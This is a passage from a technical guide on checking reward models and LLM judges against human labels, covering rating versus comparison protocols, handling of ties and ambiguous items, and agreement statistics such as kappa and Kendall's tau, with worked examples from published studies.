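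Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had an overall preference. The researchers take this as support for their view that comparisons separate answers more finely than a five-point scale. The way they combined the labels weakens that argument. Raters could not declare a tie, and the researchers averaged the three most similar of three to five labels and rounded the result. Suppose that raters see no difference and toss a coin between the two "slightly better" options:

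- With three raters, all three coins match 25% of the time, and otherwise the average rounds to zero.
- With four raters, at least three coins match 62.5% of the time.
- With five raters, at least three coins always match, so the procedure always finds a preference.

The observed 45.5% lies well within this range. Some of these preferences are probably real, but the share alone cannot show how many.

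### Whether the test favours the protocol used in training

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions. Crowdworkers then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some compared the two answers directly, and others rated each separately. The table shows how much higher the win rate was for each reward model's picks than for a randomly drawn Alpaca-7B answer, counting ties as half a win.

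| Evaluation by people | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that evaluation favours the system trained under the same protocol. The human judgements only partly support this, because the advantage seen under one protocol disappeared under the other but did not clearly reverse. The reward model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers. When people rated answers, the other reward model led by 0.7 points, far less than the margin of error of roughly 4 points on each win rate.

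The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging. With smaller reward models, its ratings favoured the reward model trained on ratings by 47.7% to 42.0%, and its comparisons favoured the one trained on comparisons by 47.3% to 43.9%. The reversal persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the training method does not explain it. But the training labels also came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so each reward model had learned that judge's tendencies under one protocol and then did well when the judge used the same protocol.

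A test based on preferences does not always favour reward models trained on preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia researchers trained reward models on matched scores and preferences and tested them on RewardBench's preference pairs. A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences reached 91.5%, or 92.7% when training gave more weight to stronger preferences. Using both kinds of label gave the best results. A model trained first on scores and then on preferences reached 93.7%, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1%.

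A reward model may, but need not, score better on test labels collected the same way as its training labels. This matters most when developers choose between reward models trained on different kinds of labels, because using only one kind of test label could determine which model scores higher.

### Metrics under four summarisation protocols

Liu and colleagues kept the outputs and the automatic metrics fixed and changed only the human protocol. They took summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems and drew raters from one pool of crowdworkers. The summaries belong to a larger benchmark called RoSE. Under three of the protocols, workers gave scores from 1 to 5:

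- **Without the article:** how good is this summary, judged by itself?
- **With the article:** does the summary cover the article's important information?
- **Against a reference:** how similar is the content to that of a human-written summary?

The fourth protocol was the checklist of facts. Because a longer summary can include more facts simply by being longer, the researchers reduced the score of any summary longer than the reference. If $f$ is the share of facts found, $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty, the adjusted score is

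$$\tilde f = f\cdot e^{\min\left(0,\ (1-|s|/|r|)/\alpha\right)}$$

They chose $\alpha$ so that the adjusted score no longer rose with length. The adjustment can change which system ranks higher. On the full benchmark of 500 articles, GSum's summaries covered 44.5% of the facts and BRIO's covered 44.0%. But GSum's summaries were longer, and after the adjustment BRIO scored 37.2 and GSum scored 34.9.

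Whether workers saw the article made little difference to their scores. The systems' average scores with the article and without it had a correlation of 0.93, and both rose strongly with summary length. The scores given with the article had a correlation of −0.09 with the adjusted checklist scores.

How well each metric agreed with the human ranking depended on the protocol. The next table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the 12 systems and the human ranking. ROUGE-1 is the single-word version of ROUGE, CHRF counts shared sequences of characters, and Lite³Pyramid automatically checks for facts from the reference.

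| Metric | Without the article | With the article | Against a reference | Adjusted checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| CHRF | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.12 |

With 12 systems, unrelated rankings can easily produce values up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the small values are indistinguishable from zero, but the large changes are well beyond that range. A researcher who had workers read the article would pick Lite³Pyramid and reject ROUGE-1, while one who had them compare each summary with a reference would do the reverse.

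The formula for the checklist score can affect how well a metric appears to agree with it. Lite³Pyramid had a correlation of 0.85 with the unadjusted score on 500 articles, but only 0.12 with the adjusted score on 100 articles. The researchers also used slightly different versions of the metric in the two tests, but the adjusted score's length penalty probably accounts for much of the drop.

Liu and colleagues favour the checklist, partly because raters agree on it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for the checklist in the full benchmark and between 0.22 and 0.35 for the three kinds of score. This is a strong argument for using the checklist to measure whether a summary contains what the reference contains, but a weaker one for using it to measure quality, because the workers did not like the references. In a separate comparison that included GPT-3, workers who had the article gave the human-written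 references the lowest average score, 2.94, and GPT-3 the highest, 3.76, even though GPT-3 came last on the checklist.

The researchers suspect that workers' general tastes override the instructions. Four workers gave scores both with and without the article. Their scores with the article correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.40) than with other workers' scores (0.19). The sample is small, but it suggests that people asked about one quality may not judge it.

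### What an overall preference can hide

The same problem is more serious in medicine. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) studied six systems that summarise the evidence from several medical studies. Two annotators with biomedical training checked nearly 600 summaries against human-written conclusions. They recorded whether each summary was fluent, whether it named the right patients, treatment and outcome, and whether it gave the right direction of effect (whether the treatment helped, harmed or made no difference). Separately, five raters chose which of two summaries better reflected the human-written conclusion.

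The system ranked second in the pairwise choices was first for fluency but last for direction of effect. The system with the best score for direction was only fourth in the pairwise choices. Although raters were judging which summary was more accurate, their choices tracked fluency and the naming of patients and treatments more closely than correct reporting of whether the treatment worked. A reward model that matched these choices perfectly could still prefer summaries that get the main finding wrong.

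The rankings are uncertain. They cover only six systems, and when the researchers resampled the pairwise choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original. The five raters also seemed to weigh the aspects differently. On the checklist, the annotators agreed well on the direction of effect, with a kappa of about 0.8, but poorly on whether the outcome matched, with a kappa of 0.24. Because reliability can differ this much between questions on the same checklist, developers should report agreement for each one.

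A difference between a round of ranking and a round of scoring need not come from the protocol, because two rounds of ranking can also differ substantially. In *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Choshen and Abend (2018) compared two sets of human rankings of the same grammar correction systems. Two research groups had collected the rankings at about the same time, using different sentences and different raters. BLEU had a correlation of 0.46 with one ranking and −0.13 with the other. M², the field's standard metric, had correlations of 0.40 and 0.70.

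Choshen and Abend also propose a method that doesn't need human rankings. They take sentences for which people have already listed the necessary corrections, apply only some of the corrections, and treat a version with more corrections as better than one with fewer. A good metric should reproduce that order. Across whole collections of sentences, the correlation with this order was 0.06 for M², against 0.63 with the two human rankings combined. For LT, a metric that only counts grammatical errors, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The order is more certain than any human ranking, but it covers only corrections that people listed. LT would also give full marks to a grammatical sentence with a completely different meaning.

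### Marked errors and expert raters

Kocmi and colleagues tested whether translation researchers need MQM's trained experts. Their protocol, Error Span Annotation, asks bilingual speakers or translators to mark errors as minor or major, without classifying them further, and then to score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. The researchers applied this protocol and MQM to English–German translations by 12 systems and one human. They also used existing direct scores, which raters had given without marking errors. Their standard for comparison was an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign.

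Error Span Annotation and the new round of MQM each ranked 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the yardstick, which was itself an MQM campaign. That should have favoured MQM, so the result for Error Span Annotation is more convincing. Direct scores did clearly worse, and they placed the human translation in the second group, though it came first in the yardstick. Error Span Annotation raters were about a third faster than the MQM experts, typically taking 34 seconds per passage against 49, and the MQM experts cost twice as much per hour.

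The advantage over direct scores almost disappeared on single passages, where Kendall's tau with the yardstick was 0.23 and 0.25 for two rounds of Error Span Annotation, 0.21 for direct scores and 0.19 for the new round of MQM. A reward model has to score single outputs, so for this purpose the study, which covers only one language pair, gives little reason to prefer experts' marks to direct scores.

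Expert labels also varied widely. Trained professionals marked 3.37 errors per passage in the earlier MQM campaign but 0.53 in the new one, on the same translations. When the new experts re-annotated the same passages two months later, they marked an overlapping error in only about 30% of cases. Reference labels are therefore not guaranteed to be stable just because a data sheet lists them as "expert annotation".

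Kocmi and colleagues planted nonsense phrases in some translations to see whether raters were paying attention. Raters using Error Span Annotation gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. MQM experts' scores fell 78% of the time, and they marked the nonsense 76% of the time. Some faults showed up only in the marks and others only in the scores, which is a reason to collect both.

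These results do not extend to anonymous crowdworkers, since all the raters were bilingual speakers or professionals. Liu and colleagues cite earlier summarisation data in which crowdworkers' labels had almost no correlation with experts'. Their own crowdworkers, who had passed a qualification test, agreed well on the checklist. Breaking a judgement into simple questions may therefore reduce the expertise raters need, although experts still have to write the questions. In the RoSE project, the researchers wrote every fact on the checklists themselves, and their in-house annotation took more than 150 hours. Developers who rely on crowdworkers for overall preferences should at least have experts label a sample, to catch mistakes that a reward model could learn.

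### Choosing a protocol

The best protocol depends on how developers will use the reward model. If it will rank answers to the same prompt, in training or to select the best of several, comparisons record the relevant judgement directly. Scores also work, especially if raters see the answers side by side and the scale is fine enough to keep ties rare. If the model will filter answers to many different prompts, developers need scores, because comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show how good those answers are overall.

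When a specific error would do harm, such as getting the direction of a medical effect wrong, developers should ask raters a separate question about it, because an overall preference may give it too little weight. They should also report the reward model's agreement on that question separately. Asking raters to mark errors suits tasks such as translation, where they can point to what is wrong, better than creative writing, where a dull story may contain nothing to mark.

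A report should state the exact question, the scale, whether raters could declare a tie, what they saw beside each answer, and how the developers combined the labels. The method of combining labels is easy to overlook, but rounding created ties in one of the datasets above, and choosing the most similar labels may have created preferences in another.

A second protocol is also worth running on a subset of the items. The same raters should do both, some weeks apart and with the items in a new order, so that differences between people are not mistaken for differences between formats. They should also repeat the main protocol on that subset, a step that neither Bansal and colleagues nor Dsouza and Kovatchev included. If raters match their own earlier choices on 80% of pairs when they repeat the comparisons and on 78% when they give scores instead, the format hardly matters, whereas a drop to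 60% would mean it matters a great deal.

Developers can then compute each candidate reward model's agreement with both sets of labels. If the same candidate ranks first under both protocols, the choice is fairly safe. If the order changes, they should trust the protocol closer to the intended use and collect more labels under it. With a subset of 200 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a reversal like that of ROUGE-1 in the summarisation data, but too large to detect a difference of two or three points between similar reward models.

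## Handling ties, ambiguous items and several acceptable answers

Several people may label each item, and they often disagree. Before computing an agreement statistic, developers have to turn these labels into something they can compare with the reward model's scores. They also have to decide what to do when raters see no difference between two answers or think that more than one label is right.

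### From several votes to one reference label

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and six prefer A. A majority vote makes A the reference label and discards the size of the majority, so 6–4 counts the same as 10–0. Averaging the votes, with A as 1 and B as 0, keeps that information by giving 0.6, the share of votes for A.

The mean of ratings on a scale can hide disagreement. Five ratings of 1 and five ratings of 5 average 3, and so do ten ratings of 3, although the raters are deeply split in the first case and unanimous in the second. The full distribution (the share of ratings at each point on the scale) distinguishes the two cases. But it doesn't record who gave each rating, so it can't show whether the same people are in the minority every time.

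These choices can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula converts one model's scores for the 6–4 pair into a 95% chance that a rater prefers A, and the other model's scores into a 45% chance.

| | Confident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Implied chance that a rater prefers A | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Score difference (A minus B) | 2.94 | −0.20 |
| Matches the majority vote | Yes | No |
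| Squared distance from the vote share | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The confident model beats the cautious one when scored against the majority vote but loses to it when scored against the vote share. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that any two measures can conflict in this way unless one always rises when the other does.

Which result matters more depends on how developers use the model. If they only want to pick the better answer, the confident model picks the one most raters would. If they train on the scores, the size of the difference also matters, and the confident model overstates it by scoring a 6–4 preference as if it were 95–5.

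The majority label can also change with a different group of raters. If 60% of all potential raters prefer A, a new group of ten would favour A about 63% of the time, split evenly 20% of the time and favour B 17% of the time.

### When one rater would accept several answers

A single rater can think that two labels are both right, but a vote share represents disagreement only as a difference between people. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) gives two reasons why more than one label may be right. A task is ambiguous if the instruction lacks the context needed to infer what the speaker meant. For example, a joke between friends may be toxic or harmless depending on context the rater can't see. A task is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

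Most protocols ask raters for exactly one label, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. This hides cases where a rater finds more than one label acceptable. They propose instead asking raters to select every option that could reasonably apply, and they call the selected options a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both.

They connect the two formats with a model of how people arrive at a forced choice:

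$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who would give each response set on careful reflection, so it captures real differences in how people interpret the item. The matrix $E$ gives the probability that carelessness turns one response set into another. The matrix $F$ gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when only one is allowed. $O$ is the resulting distribution of forced choices, which developers observe.

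Suppose 30% of raters consider a chatbot answer harmful, 40% consider it harmless, and 30% think either label is reasonable, and that nobody makes a mistake. If the raters who accept either label pick "yes, harmful" half the time, 45% of all votes are "yes". That share rises to 54% if they pick it 80% of the time and falls to 36% if they pick it 20% of the time. The majority label can therefore change from "no" to "yes" without anyone changing their mind about the answer.

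Votes alone can't show which answers raters consider reasonable. A vote of 45% "yes" could come from these raters, or from a group in which 45% accept only "yes", 55% accept only "no" and nobody accepts both. Collecting thousands more votes would only measure the 45% more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only when every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, developers can do this by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

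They favor response sets because they think whoever uses the scores should decide how to treat unclear items. A moderator may want to remove every comment that is toxic under some reasonable reading, while a researcher may want to count only the clear cases. With forced choice, the raters' habits determine how unclear items are treated before anyone uses the scores. However, response sets don't record which of the acceptable options a rater finds more natural, which some users will want to know.

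### How forced choice can favour the worse judge

Suppose developers want to identify harmful advice in 100 chatbot answers. Raters agree that 40 are harmful and 30 are harmless. For the other 30, every rater thinks both labels are reasonable but picks "harmful" 80% of the time when forced to choose, so the majority label is "harmful".

Model X distinguishes all three groups perfectly, but it labels the unclear answers "harmless" when forced to choose. Model Y allows only one label per answer. It labels the 30 unclear answers "harmful" and makes 15 real mistakes, missing 10 of the harmful answers and flagging 5 of the harmless ones.

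| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice agreement with the majority | 70% | 85% |
| Correct decisions if developers remove anything that could reasonably be called harmful | 100% | 85% |
| Correct decisions if developers remove only what is clearly harmful | 100% | 55% |
| Estimated share of answers that could reasonably be called harmful (true share 70%) | 70% | 65% |

Y ranks first on forced-choice agreement because its choices on unclear answers happen to match people's. X is better for both filtering policies and for estimating prevalence, the share of outputs with some property.

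X's advantage depends on developers also asking it for every reasonable label when they use it. If they force it to choose one, X will remove only the 40 clearly harmful answers. It will then be right 70% of the time under the stricter policy, which also removes the unclear answers, while Y will be right 85% of the time. Developers who plan to force a choice should therefore test the models that way, but compare the results with the decisions they want to make.

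### The evidence from real ratings

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models on 11 existing sets of human ratings. The tasks included judging whether comments were toxic, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether summaries were relevant or factually consistent. Most datasets had 3 to 100 ratings per item. Each model answered every question in both formats.

On the toxicity task, Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with people's response sets, but it ranked seventh of eight models on forced-choice agreement. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on that measure, yet its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. In the published version of the paper, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report a largest loss of 31%.

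These figures depend on an assumption. The datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers inferred response sets using a parameter, $\beta$. For toxicity, $\beta$ is the probability that a rater who did not choose "toxic" would still have accepted that label as reasonable. If 30% of raters choose "toxic" and $\beta$ is 0.3, the inferred share who accept "toxic" is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 51%. At a threshold of 50%, the comment now counts as toxic.

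The paper's first version, which compared five models on toxicity, shows how much the result depends on this parameter. The table gives the share of comments on which each model's decision matched the inferred human decision.

| $\beta$ | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Forced-choice agreement selects Sonnet in every row. Sonnet is the right choice among the five models up to a $\beta$ of 0.2, but at 0.3 choosing it loses 0.29 out of 0.84, the 34% loss that the first version reports. The mean squared error between response sets, which the researchers recommend instead, does badly when $\beta$ is 0. It selects Mistral Small, whose decisions match people's on only 6% of comments.

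The table also casts doubt on Mistral Small as a judge. Raising $\beta$ can only change people's inferred decisions from "not toxic" to "toxic". Mistral Small matched 6% of these decisions at the low end of the $\beta$ range and all of them at the high end, so it must have called at least about 94% of the comments toxic. Assuming a high $\beta$ therefore favored a judge that flagged nearly everything.

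The sample made such swings more likely. For the toxicity task, the later version's appendix describes choosing comments with an observed agreement between 0.2 and 0.5, so the sample contained many disputed comments. The loss of about 30% applies to disputed items under one assumption about raters, so it is not a good estimate for an ordinary test set.

The evidence about models is stronger because the researchers asked them both questions directly. When a model chose the negative label, it sometimes also accepted the positive one, and how often it did so varied between models on the same task and between tasks. Two models with similar forced choices can therefore differ in which labels they accept. Only response sets from people can show whether people differ from models in the same way.

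Guerdan and colleagues also simulated raters and judges, and found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. However, one rating was as useful as three when every response set had its own option in the question. Rater error affected the ranking of judges less than forced choice did, but the simulation's design favoured that result because the simulated judges' differences from people were unrelated to the raters' errors. Real reward models learn from human labels and can pick up the raters' mistakes.

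### High agreement that misses the bad items

Forced choice can also produce high agreement when most items are uncontroversial. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests made of minimal pairs. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in one grammatical respect, and only one is meant to be acceptable. Test builders ask people to check the pairs because native speakers sometimes reject the intended answer.

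Tang and Qu examined whether language models could do this checking. They used 348 English pairs with about 20 human judgements each and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French with 12 each. They counted a pair as unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, so even splits counted as unsupported. By this rule, 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs were unsupported.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked the pairs in two ways. Under forced choice, a model picked the better sentence, and the researchers flagged the pair if it picked the unintended one. Under rating, the model scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged the pair if the intended sentence did not score higher. They compared the models and small panels of people with the remaining human judges. These are the English results:

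| | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported pairs found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Models, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Models, ratings | 81–90% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

The check is meant to find unsupported pairs, and the forced-choice models found fewer than half as many of them as a single person did. Judged by agreement alone, the models look at least as good as a panel of five. But only 19 of the 348 pairs are unsupported, so a checker that approved every pair without reading it would also agree with the majority about 95% of the time.

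The rating models caught more of the unsupported pairs but also raised false alarms. Across the two languages, they flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported, partly because they flagged pairs with equal scores. When the researchers approved those pairs instead, the models found fewer unsupported pairs, and the overall conclusions stayed the same.

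The English comparison is imprecise because it includes only 19 unsupported pairs. The best model scored 0.08 below a three-person panel on a combined measure of finding unsupported pairs and avoiding false alarms, with a margin from 0.30 below to 0.15 above. The forced-choice models did better in French, where they found 38–46% of the unsupported pairs, compared with 50% for one person.

Unsupported pairs aren't always faulty. One French pair differs only in whether "the majority of Pierre's friends" takes a singular or a plural verb. The judges split evenly, probably because both forms are in use, and none of the models flagged the pair in either format. A test that counts only one form as correct penalises a language model for a choice that half the native speakers would make.

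Deleting the items that a model flags can inflate accuracy scores. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models on pairs that people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that their main checker, Gemini with ratings, had flagged than on the pairs it had accepted. Removing all flagged pairs raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged. The order of the models hardly changed, so the removal mainly distorted absolute scores. When they repeated the test in Dutch under a plan fixed in advance, the gap between flagged and accepted pairs was 13.4 points.

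The same could happen when developers check a reward model. If they use an LLM judge to discard "ambiguous" pairs, they may remove the pairs on which the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes, and so overstate the reward model's accuracy. Sending flagged pairs to more human raters is safer.

### What dropping ties does to accuracy

Pairwise accuracy requires a preferred answer, so it isn't obvious how to count a pair that people call equal. Many tests leave such pairs out. Suppose people prefer one answer in 60 of 100 pairs and call the other 40 equal. A reward model with continuous scores will score one answer higher in almost every pair. Suppose it agrees with people on 48 of the 60.

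| Treatment of the 40 tied pairs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Give half credit for each | 68% (68 of 100) |
| Count each as an error | 48% (48 of 100) |

All three figures come from the same scores. Half credit for ties adds 20 points to every reward model that always picks a winner. This doesn't change the order of those models, but it shrinks a difference of 10 percentage points to 6. Rank correlations also need a way to handle ties, and Kendall's tau-b includes terms for them.

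Dropping ties makes the sample easier, because tied pairs are mostly close in quality. It also hides how the reward model scores those pairs. One reward model might give nearly equal scores to answers that people consider equal, while another might always score the longer answer much higher. Both could reach 80% agreement on the remaining pairs, but training with the second would push the system towards longer answers that people don't think are better.

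The effect is more serious when developers drop the ties that the scorer produces. An LLM judge with a coarse scale can tie often, as Landesberg's did. Suppose such a judge ties on 67 of 100 pairs and is right on 28 of the other 33. Without the ties, its accuracy is 85%, and a reward model that has no ties and gets 70 of the 100 pairs right appears much worse. With half credit for ties, the judge's accuracy drops to 61.5%, below the reward model's 70%. Scorers need to be compared on the same pairs, including those on which they tie.

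Individual votes for "equal" can also be dropped before a pair gets its reference label. If three of ten people vote for A, two for B and five for "equal", the most common vote is "equal". Dropping those five votes leaves A ahead by 3 to 2, and the pair enters the test as a preference for A. A's 60% vote share then looks the same as the 6–4 split described earlier, although only three of the ten people preferred A.

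### Ties, response sets or distributions

Allowing a tie is the easiest remedy, and it can be enough for yes-or-no questions and comparisons. The instructions have to define a tie, because people may also pick a middle option when they are unsure or have not read closely. In the toxicity data that Guerdan and colleagues used, "not toxic" and "hard to say" shared one category, so they could not separate people who saw no problem from people who couldn't decide. A comparison could offer "equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate options.

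Letting raters select every acceptable answer is better when a question has several categories, such as types of harm. It works less well on long scales. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible response sets, too many to estimate from the eight ratings per summary in one of the datasets, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced that scale to two values. Developers who already have many forced-choice labels need not replace them all. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of label on about 200 items, calculating how often people who chose one option also accepted another, and using those rates to adjust the remaining labels. The adjustment worked well in their experiments, but the response sets in those experiments were inferred.

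Comparing distributions requires no change to the question, so developers can apply it to existing data as long as they have the individual votes. It needs more than a few votes per item, since three votes on a yes-or-no question can produce only four different shares. The choice of measure matters as well. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(H\,\|\,J)=\sum_k h_k\log\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

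Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$, and $j_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The result is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an option that at least one person chose. Swapping $h_k$ and $j_k$ in the formula also changes the result. In the first toxicity study, one direction selected Sonnet 3.5 and the other selected Mistral Small. Neither direction can recover the response sets that forced-choice ratings don't record.

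Guerdan and colleagues' framework covers only questions with a fixed list of options, whereas a reward model usually outputs a continuous score. To test such a model on ties, developers can treat any score difference below a certain margin as a tie, using pairs outside the test set to choose the margin. They can also convert score differences into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and compare these with the vote shares, counting a tied vote as half a vote for each answer. If every rater calls a pair equal, each answer has a share of 0.5, and a reward model that gives one answer a 95% chance of being preferred has a squared error of 0.20. Dropping the pair from the test would hide this error.

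## Computing agreement

Once developers have a reference label for each item and a rule for ties, they can compute an agreement statistic. Some statistics measure whether the reward model ranks the answers as people do. Others measure whether its scores are as high or as low as people's. The same scores can produce a high value with one formula and zero with another.

Six answers are enough to show this. People rated them from 1 to 5, and a reward model scored them from 0 to 1.

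| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reward score | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

### Counting pairs

Six answers form 15 pairs. People gave B and C the same rating, which leaves 14 pairs with a preferred answer. The reward model puts 12 of these in the same order as people and reverses two (A with C, and E with F). Let $P$ be the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ the number in reverse order, and $T_r$ the number in which people prefer one answer but the reward model scores both equally. Then

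$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{P+\tfrac12T_r}{P+Q+T_r}$$

The result here is 12/14, or 86%. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) test LLM judges with this version of the formula, which gives half credit for the scorer's ties. One judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the two answers different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs. It ordered 63.1% of those pairs correctly, but with half credit for the ties its accuracy was 50.7%, barely better than guessing.

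Pairwise accuracy ignores the distance between two answers. Reversing a 4 and a 5 costs as much as reversing a 1 and a 5.

Kendall's tau-b uses the same counts, plus the number of pairs $T_h$ that are tied only in the human ratings:

$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T_r)(P+Q+T_h)}}$$

For the six answers, tau-b is $(12-2)/\sqrt{14\times15}$, or 0.69. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.50. Tau-b also does not account for how far apart the scores are.

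Ties in the human ratings limit how high tau-b can go. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that if people rate 100 items on a five-point scale, at least 20 items must share a rating. If the 100 ratings are spread evenly over the scale, a reward model that gives no two items the same score reaches a tau-b of only 0.90, even if it never contradicts the human ordering. Tau-b values are therefore hard to compare when the human scales had different numbers of points.

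### Correlating ranks and scores

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other. For human ratings $h_i$ and reward scores $r_i$ with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar r$,

$$r_{\text{Pearson}}=\frac{\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation for the six answers is 0.86. Adding a constant to every reward score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged, so it does not depend on how high or low the scores are overall.

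Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. The human ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5 and 6, the reward ranks are 2, 3, 1, 4, 6 and 5, and rho is 0.84. Converting scores to ranks discards the distances between them, which limits the effect of extreme values. If the reward model had scored answer F, which people rated highest, at 8.0 instead of 0.80, its ordering would have been closer to the human one and rho would have risen to 0.90. Pearson's correlation would have fallen to 0.75, because F would have been far from the line through the other points.

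*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that when both the human and the model give only yes-or-no labels, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, and Kendall's tau-b are equal. The phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient also have the same value, so reporting more than one of these statistics for such labels adds no information.

### Agreement on the label itself

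Cohen's kappa compares labels directly. Let $p_o$ be the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and $p_e$ the share on which they would match by chance if each kept using the labels as often as before. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose a human rating of 3 or more counts as good, and so does a reward model score of 0.5 or more. Three of the six answers are then good by the human ratings, and all six are good by the reward model's scores. The two labels match for three answers, so $p_o$ is 0.5. Chance agreement is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0$, also 0.5, so kappa is 0. If the cut-off for the reward model were 0.65 instead, only D, E and F would be good by its scores, and kappa would be 1 with the same scores.

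Kappa is also useful when one label is so common that raw agreement looks high, as with the minimal pairs that Tang and Qu studied. If 90 of 100 answers are acceptable and a reward model accepts all 100, it agrees with people 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Rao and Callison-Burch compare a judge that fails in this way with one that finds five of the ten items in the rare class and raises no false alarms. The second judge's agreement is 95%, only five percentage points higher, but its kappa is 0.64.

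Kappa's correction for chance agreement makes it depend on how common each label is. If people and the reward model both accept half of the answers and agree on 90%, kappa is 0.80. If both accept 90% of the answers and still agree on 90%, kappa is 0.44. Developers therefore can't directly compare kappas from samples with very different shares of acceptable answers.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish wrong rejections from wrong acceptances. With 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable answers, a reward model has a kappa of 0.80 whether its only mistakes are rejecting 10 acceptable answers or accepting 10 unacceptable ones. For a safety filter, accepting unacceptable answers is usually worse. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the four counts behind the statistic (correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections), which takes almost no space.

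They also recommend reporting kappa beside the phi coefficient, because the two are equal only when the judge accepts as many items as people do. However, the gap between kappa and phi is a weak signal of a difference in acceptance rates. In their example, people accept 50% of items and the judge accepts 60%, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. Stating the two acceptance rates shows the difference more clearly.

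For ratings with more than two steps, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as being as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa corrects this:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{ij}w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of items to which one rater gave $i$ and the other gave $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that mismatch. Developers choose the penalties, so they have to report them.

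### Several raters and numerical scores

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters and to items with missing labels:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between all pairs of labels in the data set. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference. For unordered categories, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

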